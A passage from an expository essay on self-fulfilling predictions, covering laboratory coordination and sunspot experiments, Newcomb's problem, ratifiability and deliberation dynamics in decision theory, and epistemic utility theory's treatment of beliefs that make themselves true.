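All seven large groups ended with a lowest effort of 1, and about seven in ten players chose it in the last round. Van Huyck and his colleagues concluded that such groups are extremely unlikely to select the payoff-dominant equilibrium (reported in Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote, 2004). According to *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001), pairs reached the best equilibrium even in unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 reached it only after they had coordinated well in another version of the game.

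Small perturbations explain the large groups' choices well. Morris and Shin mention a result that slight noise in the players' efforts selects the equilibrium that maximises the potential. In this game the potential is 0.2 times the lowest effort minus 0.1 times the sum of all efforts. With more than two players, it is highest when everyone chooses 1. With two players, all seven equilibria tie, so the result doesn't predict which one pairs will choose. Something else must have led them to 7, and the obvious candidate is its higher payoff.

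Crawford's statistical analysis suggests that noise plays a different role than it does in the long-run models. The players' initial uncertainty about each other was high, and it fell steadily to zero as they learned. The early variation pushed the group toward an equilibrium, where it stayed. If that is typical, people stop making mistakes long before enough mistakes coincide to move a group from one equilibrium to another. The laboratory outcomes depend on the payoffs, the size of the group and chance in the first few rounds.

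Heinemann and colleagues tested global games more directly, with 345 students in 25 sessions of 15 players. A player could take a safe payoff of 20 or 50, or choose a risky option that paid an amount Y if enough of the others chose it and nothing otherwise. Y varied between 10 and 90, and a higher Y lowered the number of players needed. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each player saw a private figure within 10 of it. The table shows the lowest Y at which the risky option succeeded, or should have succeeded, for players new to the experiment.

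| Safe payoff | Players needed at Y = 50 | Payoff-dominant cutoff | Global-game prediction, private figures | Observed, private figures | Observed, public figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | 8 | 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

When the safe payoff was 20, the theory predicted the cutoff of players with private figures to within about three points. When it was 50, they took the risk much more readily than predicted, with a cutoff close to the payoff-dominant one. The rows where five players were needed deserve less weight because they come from only two sessions for each kind of information.

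Outcomes were predictable when everyone saw Y, even though public information allows several equilibria. A single cutoff cleanly separated successes from failures in 24 of 26 cases with public information, against 9 of 24 with private figures. Public information also lowered the cutoff by about 2.5 points, so the risky option succeeded slightly more often. Heinemann and colleagues describe the differences in behaviour as small in the published version of the experiment, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004).

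Different groups still settled on different cutoffs. With a safe payoff of 20 and the higher hurdle, cutoffs ranged from about 33 to 48 among new players who saw Y, and from about 38 to 50 among those with private figures. Groups that had first played with a safe payoff of 50 used cutoffs about five points lower when the safe payoff was later 20. So history mattered under both kinds of information, although the theory predicts that it has no effect when information is private.

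Other experiments also found similar behaviour under public and private information, but that behaviour differed between experiments. Heinemann and colleagues cite a study by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter in which groups with public information and groups with private information both converged to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a more recent experiment with repeated stag hunts, both approached the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The theory of small errors therefore seems to predict the direction of people's responses to payoffs better than the equilibrium they settle on.

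### Announcements that contain no information

People can also coordinate on an event unrelated to the payoffs, which economists call a sunspot. If depositors all believed the others would run whenever a coin landed heads, each would have a reason to run on heads, and the coin would predict runs perfectly.

In *Sunspots in the Laboratory* (2005), John Duffy and Eric Fisher set up markets in which traders could settle on either a high or a low price, and made random announcements that carried no information about either. Traders often followed announcements that the forecast was high or low, but not announcements of "sunshine" or "rain", because they had no shared idea of which price each word meant. They followed the high and low announcements more reliably when they submitted bids at the same time than when they could watch one another's bids arrive.

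A newspaper's forecast is well suited to be a sunspot because it names the outcome readers should expect and everyone sees it at once. At the bank, a system that knew nothing could pick 0.1 or 0.9 at random and be right either way. Depositors who could watch each other's withdrawals in real time might depend less on its prediction.

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tried false information in a much larger setting. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), 12,207 people used an online music market where they could listen to songs by unknown bands and download them. After an initial period, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity rankings for some participants, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inverted ranking as a whole did not come true.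 Participants who saw the inverted ranking also downloaded fewer songs overall.

The recovery suggests that the best songs had only one level of popularity that could last, and that the false ranking only delayed their return to it. It is less clear that the other songs had two such levels. An inverted ranking can persist for a while because opinion changes slowly, and more of the songs might have returned to their old places in a longer experiment.

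### Whether the selected outcome is a good one

None of these methods considers how much people would like the result. With very accurate private estimates, a bank with a strength of 0.4 suffers a run and its depositors get nothing, although each would have gained 0.4 if all had stayed. Rare mistakes lead the hunters to settle on hunting hare, which gives them 6 each instead of 8. In the long run, the bank's forecast is usually near 0.1, the best of the three self-consistent forecasts for depositors, but it stays there only because of the shape of one curve.

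Talking can help people avoid a bad equilibrium when they have no reason to mislead each other. Morris and Shin consider two players who can tell each other their estimates before choosing whether to invest. If each player gains from the other's investment only by investing too, honest talk can lead them to the best outcome. If each gains a little from the other's investment whether or not they invest themselves, each has a reason to sound optimistic whatever their estimate, and fully honest talk breaks down. Depositors are probably in this second position, because even someone about to withdraw her savings would rather the others left theirs in until she had been paid.

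## Deciding when one's own choice has been predicted

Someone whose own choice has been predicted will make the prediction right or wrong by what she does, whereas a single depositor can do little to make the newspaper's forecast true or false. Since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle known as Newcomb's problem, philosophers have argued about how such a person should choose.

In this puzzle, a person faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. If the predictor forecast that she would take only the opaque box, it put the million inside. Otherwise, it left that box empty. She knows all this but doesn't know the forecast, and nothing she does now can change what the box contains.

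### Two predictions that could both be right

If the predictor never makes mistakes, there are two self-consistent pairs of prediction and act. Either the predictor expects her to take one box and she does, which gives her $1,000,000, or it expects her to take both and she does, which gives her $1,000. Which pair occurs depends on how she reasons, not on the predictor's accuracy.

An evidential decision theorist judges an act by what she would expect to receive if she learned that she had chosen it. Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice she makes. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000R, and taking both is worth 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000, so one box is better whenever R is above 0.5005. If R = 1, she is choosing the better of the two self-consistent pairs of prediction and choice.

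Causal decision theorists count only what an act causes. If such a theorist assigns probability p to the million being in the opaque box, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p to her and taking both is worth 1,000 more. She therefore takes both whatever p is, and a perfect predictor will have left the opaque box empty. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) likens a two-boxer, who holds the prediction fixed, to players in a Nash equilibrium, who hold each other's strategies fixed. The paper's alternative equilibrium lets the prediction vary with the choice, even though the prediction came first.

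*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) proposes a third approach, functional decision theory. An agent using it asks which output of her decision function would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everything that computes that function. If the predictor runs a copy of her reasoning, the same output determines both the forecast and her act. The output "one box" then leads to $1,000,000 and "both boxes" to $1,000, so she takes one box. A predictor who relied only on statistics about people like her would not be computing her function, so she would lose this reason for taking one box.

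In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues that the predictor's method matters to a causal reasoner too. He describes a predictor that could be built today, which sorts people into categories and predicts from each category's past choices. It would easily be accurate enough for evidential theorists to take one box, but Neal argues that people should take both. He thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating a person's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation is conscious, a person facing the boxes can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real person's box. If she is equally likely to be either, taking one box has a 50% chance of adding $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, so causal reasoning also leads her to take one box. The argument depends on a disputed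 view of consciousness and assumes that the simulated person cares about what the real one receives.

Critics of causal theory often point out that one-boxers end up richer. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2008) replies with a case in which evidential reasoners predictably lose. Mary, an evidential reasoner, bets on a series of baseball games that the Yankees win 90 per cent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. The Red Sox bet is better if she hears that she will win, because it wins $2 instead of $1, and also if she hears that she will lose, because it loses $1 instead of $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal reasoner who ignores the announcements and bets on the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents a game.

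So each kind of reasoner does predictably worse than the other in some situation. Mary's loss shows that making more money in one puzzle is weak evidence for a general theory of choice, but it does not show that two-boxers are right.

### Options that survive being chosen

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits Richard Jeffrey with bringing an equilibrium concept into the theory of individual choice. Jeffrey had built his theory without causal notions, and in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* he added a test he called ratifiability. An option is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as every alternative when one supposes that one has decided on it.

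To apply the test, suppose she has decided on an option but has not yet acted. She updates her beliefs about the prediction based on that decision, then compares carrying it out with switching. The table shows this comparison for Newcomb's problem and two other problems explained below, assuming a perfect predictor and causal reasoning.

| Problem | Option she has decided on | Result of carrying it out | Result of switching | Ratifiable? |
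|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | No |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | $1,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Nice demon | Box A | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Nice demon | Box B | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Death in Damascus | Damascus | Death | Life | No |
| Death in Damascus | Aleppo | Death | Life | No |

An agent may therefore have one ratifiable option, several or none. If the predictor announced its prediction to a causal reasoner, the prediction would come true exactly when it named a ratifiable option. If she heard that the predictor expected her to take one box, she would take both. "One box" is a self-consistent prediction only if the agent doesn't hear it or doesn't reason causally.

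Philosophers disagree about how much weight ratifiability deserves. In a talk, Joyce (2009) distinguishes two principles. The strong one forbids any choice that a person knows she will regret as soon as she makes it. The weak one forbids such a choice only if she has an alternative she would not regret. In Death in Damascus, the strong principle forbids every pure option, while the weak one permits them all. In the nice demon case, she would regret neither box, so neither principle helps her choose.

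### A predictor that rewards being right

In 1982 Brian Skyrms described a "nice demon" that predicts where a person will look and puts a prize there. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) discusses a version with prizes of 1 and 2, and treats the box with the larger prize as the rational choice. The difficulty is clearer when the prizes differ more. Suppose the demon puts 10 in box A if it predicts that she will choose A, or 1 in box B if it predicts B, and leaves the other box empty.

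Let x be her credence (her subjective probability) that she will choose A. If she thinks the demon is perfect, x is also her probability that the 10 is in box A. The causal expected values are then

A: 10x, and B: 1 − x.

A and B have equal value when x, the probability she gives to choosing A, is 1/11, or about 0.09. Someone who is 85 per cent sure that she will choose B values A at 1.5 and B at 0.85, so she has reason to change her mind. Someone who is 95 per cent sure values A at only 0.5 and B at 0.95. She chooses B, finds the prize of 1 there, and has no reason to think she made a mistake.

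These two people know the same things about the demon and want the same things, and differ only in what they expect themselves to do. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, say that a theory has Decision Dependence if, according to it, what a person ought to do at a certain time, given her beliefs, sometimes depends on what she believes she will do then. With the nice demon, the decision is self-reinforcing, because the more confident a person is that she will take a given box, the better that box looks.

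The worse box is ratifiable only if the demon is very accurate. Suppose it is right with probability R whichever box she chooses. If she is certain that she will choose B, she still gives probability 1 − R to the 10 being in A. Box A is then worth 10(1 − R) and box B is worth R, so B is ratifiable only if R is at least 10/11, or about 91 per cent. At 95 per cent accuracy she settles on B only if x starts below about 0.045, and at 90 per cent she moves to A wherever x starts. As in the bank example, there are several self-consistent answers only if the prediction is strongly connected to what makes it true.

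A more elaborate problem from the literature has the same structure. In Arif Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance" problem, as Neal presents it, the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expects one box and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, the person must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, so she will make that bet if the predictor's accuracy is above 75 per cent. Knowing this in advance, she faces these totals:

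| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $125 | −$75 |
| She takes both boxes | $25 | $25 |

Taking one box is better exactly when she thinks the predictor more likely than not expected her to. Deciding to take one box makes her more confident of that, and deciding to take both makes her less confident. Ahmed concludes that her initial belief determines her choice. When the predictor is 80 per cent accurate, people who settle on one box receive $85 on average, and people who settle on both receive $25. Neal doubts that a reflective person would stop there. Once she noticed that her choice depended on a first impression she had hardly thought about, she would probably reconsider that impression.

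### Deliberation as repeated correction

Skyrms turned this kind of reflection into a step-by-step process. The person calculates what each option is worth given her current beliefs, raises her credence that she will choose the better one, updates her beliefs about the prediction and calculates again. Skyrms required the rule for these updates to "seek the good", a condition Armendt (2019) explains in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A rule meets this condition if it raises the probability only of options that are better than the status quo, and also raises the total probability of those better options. The status quo is the average value of all the options, weighted by her current credences that she will choose them.

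One simple rule of this kind multiplies each option's credence by its current value, then rescales the credences to add up to 1. For the nice demon, the odds of choosing A after each round are ten times the square of the previous odds. The rule gives these results for four starting credences.

| Initial credence in A | After 1 round | After 2 | After 4 | After 6 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
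| 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.09 | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.077 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.132 | 0.351 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 0.50 | 0.909 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Deliberation works here as retraining did on the newspaper's forecast. It has attracting points at 0 and 1 and a repelling point at 1/11, so thinking longer makes a person more certain of her choice but doesn't improve it.

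Starting from indifference avoids the worse box in the nice demon case, but the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes on his blog that cases where indifference leads to a worse equilibrium are easy to construct. The stag hunt from the previous section becomes such a case if a perfect predictor replaces the other hunter and the payoffs stay the same. A person who thinks both predictions equally likely prefers the safer hare, so she moves towards it and ends up with 6, although she could have settled on stag and received 8.

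### When every option undermines itself

Armendt quotes a story from Allan Gibbard and William Harper in which a man meets Death in Damascus. Death says he is coming for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that their appointment was there all along. Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if he is in the city written in the book and survives if he is in the other.

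Once the man decides to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think the book says Aleppo, and so to stay in Damascus. Deciding to stay likewise gives him reason to go. Suppose survival is worth 10 to him, the journey is worth −1 and the predictions are perfect. If a is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, staying is worth 10a and going is worth 10(1 − a) − 1. The two are equal at a = 0.45. Below that, he has reason to lean more towards Aleppo, and above it, less.

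So 0.45 is an attracting point, and the only equilibrium. If the man adjusts his credence continuously, it moves smoothly towards 0.45. If he adjusts it in large steps, it may swing back and forth across 0.45, as retraining did when it overshot, but Armendt notes that it will still converge if the adjustments shrink over time. At the equilibrium the options are tied, so he has no further reason to change his mind, but he still has to choose where to go.

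Arntzenius calls such an end point a "mixed decision", by which he means having certain credences about one's own acts at the end of deliberation, not tossing a weighted coin. He admits that this view is odd. His theory evaluates the man's credences rather than his journey to Aleppo. Allowing mixed decisions guarantees at least one equilibrium, a stable set of credences, if a person has finitely many options and updates her credences continuously. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also guarantees that the newspaper has a correct forecast.

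In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects that for many of these cases the proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities. Death in Damascus gives some idea of the problem. At equilibrium, each journey has a causal expected value of 4.5, almost half the value of survival, yet the man is certain that the book is right and that he will die wherever he goes. Plommer tentatively defends a version of the process due to James Joyce. As Armendt reports it, Joyce argues that a person should use all the relevant information she can get for free before acting, and that in an unstable problem her own deliberation keeps supplying such information until she reaches equilibrium.

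Armendt thinks no such requirement is needed. He defends what he calls unadorned causal decision theory, in which a person acts on the beliefs she has when deliberation ends, whether or not she has reached an equilibrium. His main opponent is Andy Egan, who put forward several cases of this kind as counterexamples to causal theory. In the version that Arntzenius uses, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't one and −100 if he is, and not pressing it is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 8.9. But he also thinks that 90 per cent of people who would press the button are psychopaths. Once he has decided to press it, the value of pressing drops to −89. (Arntzenius prints −80, which is a slip in the arithmetic.)

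Egan considers it plainly irrational to act in such cases. Armendt replies that Egan has taken causal theory's advice for one set of beliefs and applied it to a person whose beliefs have since changed. Once Johnny thinks he is probably a psychopath, he should not press, according to causal theory. But if he then becomes confident he won't press, he again has reason to think he is safe. Egan's intuition comes from following this reasoning for one step and then stopping, with no explanation of why it should stop there.

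Armendt advises the man in Damascus to recognise the pattern and just pick a city. Schwarz supports acting without an equilibrium, using a variant in which Death predicts correctly only 60 per cent of the time but his sister kills anyone who ends up unsure what they will do. Schwarz suggests that the man should then commit to one city, which gives him a 40 per cent chance of survival, although neither city is ratifiable. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* likewise holds that an unratifiable option can be rational if the option that looks better once you have chosen the first is also unratifiable.

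Evidential and functional reasoners settle on staying in Damascus instead of switching back and forth between the cities. If the predictions are perfect, Death will find the man in whichever city he chooses, and staying spares him the journey.

### Acting on the beliefs one has

When several options are ratifiable, plain causal decision theory gives an immediate answer. A person who is 95 per cent sure that she will choose B, and who trusts the demon, has good reason to believe that B contains the prize, so taking A would go against her own beliefs about where the money is. She may also have to decide before she can think any further, and Armendt points out that deliberation usually takes time or other resources.

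This defence is weaker here than in Damascus, because her beliefs about the money depend on what she believes she will choose, and she is still choosing. Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, deny that people can have probabilities for their own acts while they deliberate. Others accept such probabilities but find it strange that they should affect the decision so much. If she thinks "I'll probably choose B" only because she read the letter B last, that accident costs her 9.

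Her belief might have better support. If she has faced this demon twenty times and chosen B every time, her 95 per cent is a reasonable estimate, and the demon has probably made the same one. But on any of those occasions she could have seen that people who choose A receive 10, and a theory on which she should always keep choosing B seems incomplete. Joyce's requirement to keep deliberating until equilibrium doesn't help, since it takes her from 95 per cent confidence in B to certainty. Armendt's advice to just pick was meant for unstable problems, where the tied options are about equally good. The nice demon's options are tied at x = 1/11, and just picking there would let chance decide between 10 and 1.

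Gallow raises a further objection in *Escaping the Cycle*, presenting a decision in which orthodox causal theory appears to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This is roughly the principle that removing an option one would not have chosen should not change which of the others one may choose. The violations lead causal reasoners to behave in ways that others can exploit.

### Taking the best ratifiable option

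Arntzenius noticed that deliberation could end at an equilibrium with lower utility than another, depending on the initial credences and the update rule, and he thought this would be "a bit unfortunate for an ideally rational person". He therefore required such a person always to be in an equilibrium with the highest utility available. With the nice demon, she is certain that she will choose A, and she receives 10.

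Neal applies the same rule to a version of the insurance problem in which the predictor simulates the person's thoughts and the transparent box holds $40. If she doesn't know whether she is the simulation, there are two attracting equilibria. In the first, worth about $125, she takes only one box and bets that the prediction is right. In the second, worth $99.50, she bets that the prediction is wrong and is undecided about the boxes, with a 65 per cent probability of taking only one. Neal chooses the first because it is worth more, and evidential theory gives the same answer.

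The rule specifies where a person should end up but not how she gets there. If she is 95 per cent sure of B, she calculates that A is worth only 0.5, and nothing she has learned about the demon supports a different credence. Raising her credence in A because that would be profitable looks like wishful thinking, as does believing in one's own success because the belief makes success likelier. Arntzenius would answer that an ideally rational person never had the wrong credence. He calls the model of step-by-step deliberation a "crutch" for seeing that equilibria exist. His answer is consistent, but it offers little help to an actual person who starts with a credence of 0.05 in A.

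It is also unclear what "best" should mean to a causal reasoner. Suppose the demon pays a bonus of 100 to anyone it predicts will choose B, whichever box she then takes. If the demon predicted A, she gets 10 from A and 0 from B. If it predicted B, she gets 100 from A and 101 from B. Both boxes are still ratifiable, and because her choice can't affect the bonus, the dividing line for deliberation is still x = 1/11. But the best ratifiable option is now B, which yields 101 if predicted, while A yields 10 if predicted. Choosing B to get a bonus that the demon has already awarded or withheld closely resembles taking one box to get the million, and causal theorists reject that reasoning.

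Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, revises causal theory to separate the bonus from the prize. On this theory, a person should attend to news about whether her act would improve matters, and ignore news about how good things were before she acted. In the original problem, choosing A is a sign that A pays 10 more than B would, while choosing B is a sign that B pays only 1 more than A would, so the theory favours A. The bonus doesn't alter either gain, so it doesn't alter the choice. The advice is also the same whatever probability she assigns to her own acts, so it no longer depends on a hunch. But when the demon adds the bonus, people who follow the theory receive 10, while people who choose B receive 101. Anyone who thinks two-boxers' lower winnings count against two-boxing will have the same objection to Gallow's theory.

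### Choosing a policy before the prediction

If a person can bind herself before the demon examines her, the theories agree. Committing to A causes the demon to put 10 in box A, so even a causal reasoner would commit to A. If the bonus is available, she would commit to B instead and receive 101, because that commitment would cause the demon to award the bonus.

Users of functional decision theory choose as if they were still at that earlier stage, even if they never had a chance to commit. Users of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, choose a plan for what to do after each possible observation, and judge it by the beliefs they had before observing anything. Under either theory, a person's initial hunch about which box she will take doesn't affect the calculation.

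The effect is easiest to see if the demon uses transparent boxes, so that she sees the prediction before she chooses. The prediction then works like the newspaper's published forecast, and her policy is the response function. If her policy is to take whichever box is full, either prediction would come true, so the demon decides between them. It might predict B every time and never be wrong. If her policy is to take A whatever she sees, only the prediction "A" would come true, so an accurate demon must put 10 in box A. She has then chosen a response function with a single fixed point, rather than choosing among the fixed points of a given function.

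If the demon is wrong about her one time in a hundred, she receives 9.9 on average, but when it is wrong, she sees 1 in box B and her policy requires her to take the empty box A. Arntzenius describes a Newcomb problem with visible contents in which the predictor rewards people who take only one box even when they can see the money in the other. He calls such people insane and says that their greater wealth is no evidence that they are rational. A defender of policies can reply that she averages 9.9 because she is someone who would take the empty box. If she planned to follow the policy only when it benefited her, she would have a different policy, and an accurate demon would treat her differently.

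That reply assumes that the prediction depends on her policy, so it doesn't apply to Neal's statistical predictor, which uses the past choices of people in her category. Adopting a better policy today doesn't change that record. Most real predictions of people fall between this predictor and a perfect simulation. To use functional decision theory in those cases, she must judge whether the predictor is computing her decision function or only something similar. She must also work out what the world would be like if that function had a different output from its actual one, and philosophers have no agreed method for doing so. The first judgement is easier for programs that can read each other's source code, since each can inspect exactly what the other computes.

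## What evidence says when each belief would make itself true

A belief can make itself true even if nobody else hears of it. The philosopher William James described a mountain climber who can save himself only by a dangerous leap. He lands safely if he trusts himself, because his confidence steadies him, but he hesitates and falls if he doubts himself. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, quotes James on such cases: "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself." James added that a climber who doubts himself will also be right, because he will die.

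In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves formalized the leap. Bob stands at the edge of a chasm. If he jumps with a credence of x that he will get across, his chance of getting across is x. The response function is f(x) = x, so every credence from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. Even if Bob knows exactly how his confidence affects his jump, he can't rule out any of them, whereas knowing how depositors react narrows the correct forecasts at the bank to three.

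If he wants to live, he has an obvious practical reason to be certain of success. Philosophers disagree about whether he also has an epistemic reason to prefer one credence to another, meaning a reason that concerns only truth and evidence.

### Believing whatever one likes

David Velleman thinks that people may believe what they like when each belief would make itself true. In one of his examples, a trustworthy billionaire promises to pay a woman a million dollars if, and only if, she believes that she will become a millionaire. She will be right whether she believes that she will become one or that she won't. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that someone like her can correctly affirm any one of several contradictory propositions. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom.

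Velleman thinks people use this freedom whenever they decide something. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention*, he defines an intention as a self-fulfilling expectation that a person has because she wants it fulfilled, and that represents itself as such. Someone who decides on soup for lunch expects to have soup, and has it because she expects to. She needed no evidence about her lunch beforehand, since expecting a sandwich would have made itself true too. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* notes that James Joyce and Isaac Levi instead use the idea mainly to explain which options are rationally available to someone who is deliberating. Rik Peels, who defends believing at will in these cases, holds that knowing in advance that the belief will come true is enough to justify it.

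Critics reply that this justification comes too late to support forming the belief. Beforehand, the woman knows only that she will be a millionaire if she believes she will. This makes the belief a good one to acquire if she wants true beliefs, but it isn't evidence that she will be a millionaire. She gets that evidence only once she has the belief, so she cannot have formed the belief in response to it. On this view, she should suspend judgement until she has evidence that doesn't depend on her believing.

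Bob will find it hard to follow that advice. If suspending judgement means having a credence of 0.5, that credence is just another self-fulfilling belief, and it gives him an even chance of dying. If it means having no credence at all, Greaves's story doesn't specify his chance of success.

Suppose that people who jump without thinking clear the chasm seven times in ten. Bob can learn this before he forms any belief, and if he then adopts a credence of 0.7, it will be accurate. Requiring prior evidence can therefore select a fixed point, the baseline. But this works only because Bob's chance of success always equals his credence; in the bank's case, the baseline is not a fixed point. The frequency explains why Bob settled on 0.7, but a credence of 0.2 would also have been accurate.

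### Choosing the most accurate belief

Epistemic utility theory offers another way to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), it uses the framework of decision theory but replaces actions with epistemic states, such as credences, and ordinary utility with a measure of purely epistemic value. Most of its supporters measure that value by accuracy, and the quadratic score from earlier sections is one such measure. Suppose Bob's credence is now 0.5 and he considers changing it. The table gives his expected score under two assumptions.

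| Bob's new credence | Expected score if his chance stays at 0.5 | Expected score if his chance follows his credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

A credence of 0.5 has the best score in the middle column and the worst in the last one. When the chance follows the credence, the expected score is 1 − 2x(1 − x), which is highest if Bob is certain of success or certain of failure. His credence then matches the outcome exactly, while a credence of 0.5 is always off by 0.5. Every strictly proper score favours certainty here, because the expected score of an honest forecast is convex. But the quadratic score gives both kinds of certainty the same score, so it gives Bob no reason to prefer the one in which he lives.

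Greaves compared several epistemic decision theories, which differ in what they assume about the world when they evaluate a credence. The simplest uses a person's current probabilities and ignores any effect of changing her mind, as in the middle column. Evidential and causal theories both give the results in the last column, because Bob's confidence is a sign of success and also a cause of it.

The two theories disagree, as they do in Newcomb's problem, if confidence is a sign of success but not a cause of it. Suppose confidence doesn't help anyone to jump, but a good sense of balance makes people both confident and successful, so that success rates still match credences. Evidential theory still recommends certainty, but causal theory doesn't, because raising Bob's credence wouldn't improve his balance.

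Greaves found that a variant of causal theory handles most cases well. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein consider the case of Emily the most vexing. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. Each of the ten has a 1 − 0.5x chance of coming out, where x is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her.

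If Emily believes that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, and her best credence about each is 0.5. Her expected squared errors then add up to 2.5. If she can persuade herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of it. Her only error is then about the child she can see, and the total falls to 1. A theory on which she should maximise accuracy therefore implies that she should deny what she plainly sees. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe, and argues that any plausible theory on which only accuracy matters will imply that she should take it.

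### When accuracy favours incoherent beliefs

Michael Caie argued in the same year that accuracy can even require credences that break the laws of probability. In Carr's version of his argument, a yoga student will manage a handstand if and only if her credence that she will is at most 0.5. She has no fixed point, because doubting that she will succeed makes her succeed and being confident makes her fail. The bank whose deposits the central bank guarantees at a forecast of 0.5 has no fixed point either.

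The laws of probability require her credences in success and failure to add up to 1, and the most accurate pair that does so is 0.5 for each. She then succeeds, and her squared error is 0.25 for each credence, or 0.5 in total. If she lowers her credence in failure to 0 and keeps her credence in success at 0.5, she still succeeds, and the total falls to 0.25. Caie concludes that if rational belief aims at accuracy, she should have these incoherent credences. He prefers examples that use sentences about themselves. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, discusses a sentence that is true only if one's credence in it is below 0.5.

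This conclusion seems to contradict a well-known theorem of Joyce's, which says that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens. For the student, one such coherent set is 0.75 in success and 0.25 in failure. Its squared errors add up to 0.125 if she succeeds and 1.125 if she fails, compared with 0.25 and 1.25 for her current credences. But if she adopted the coherent set she would fail, so her total would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. The theorem holds the outcome fixed when comparing credences, even though the student's beliefs help to determine the outcome.

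Joyce answered Caie by separating the act of adopting credences from the state that results. Carr reports that Joyce compared the student to a causal decision theorist who is offered a pill that will make her take one box in Newcomb's problem. She should take the pill, even though taking one box later will be irrational. In the same way, adopting incoherent credences might be a good act even if the resulting state is bad.

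Carr doubts that this helps with self-fulfilling beliefs. If a student's chance of doing a handstand equals her credence that she will do one, then accuracy favours certainty, and certainty is not itself a bad state. The only complaint is that she reached it by a bad method, but the pursuit of accuracy recommends that same method.

### Fitting the belief to the world

Konek and Levinstein base a theory on the distinction between acts and states. In an example they borrow from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, he has made the mistake, but if the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. An act is good if it changes the world in the way one wants, whereas a belief is good if it matches the world, and it is no better for having caused the match.

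Adopting a belief is an act, so the last column of the table is the right way to evaluate it for someone who cares only about accuracy. But Konek and Levinstein regard this as a practical evaluation, like working out whether building a particle collider would improve one's knowledge. To judge the belief itself, they hold the world fixed, including any effects the belief has already had, and count the person as irrational if some other belief would be more accurate.

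This is the definition of performative stability, applied to a person's own credence, while their test for acts corresponds to performative optimality. Emily should therefore believe that the child is there, even though taking the bribe would have made her errors smaller. Bob is rational whatever his credence is, because any credence he has matches the chance it produces.

Konek and Levinstein accept that, on this theory, no credence is rational in cases like the self-defeating handstand. They reply that the world can sometimes make it impossible to be rational. Greaves had also objected that a theory using only present probabilities gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Konek and Levinstein answer that every epistemic decision theory has this feature, and that the right division is the finest one the person can make.

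Their verdict on Bob is compatible with the Uniqueness Thesis, the claim that any body of evidence makes exactly one epistemic state rational, because they assume that Bob knows his own credence. If his evidence includes his having a credence of 0.3, only 0.3 fits it, and if he had a credence of 0.8, he would have different evidence. Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't help Bob choose, because he gets the decisive evidence only by forming the belief.

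### What the evidence supports beforehand

Carr agrees that Bob-like believers need not be certain, and argues from what the evidence supports. A student might know from experience, or from brain scans, that she tends to stay uncertain in such situations. The rule that her chance of success equals her credence in success is also symmetrical between success and failure, so a credence of 0.5 seems at least permissible. And it would be strange if the same evidence supported complete belief and complete disbelief but nothing in between.

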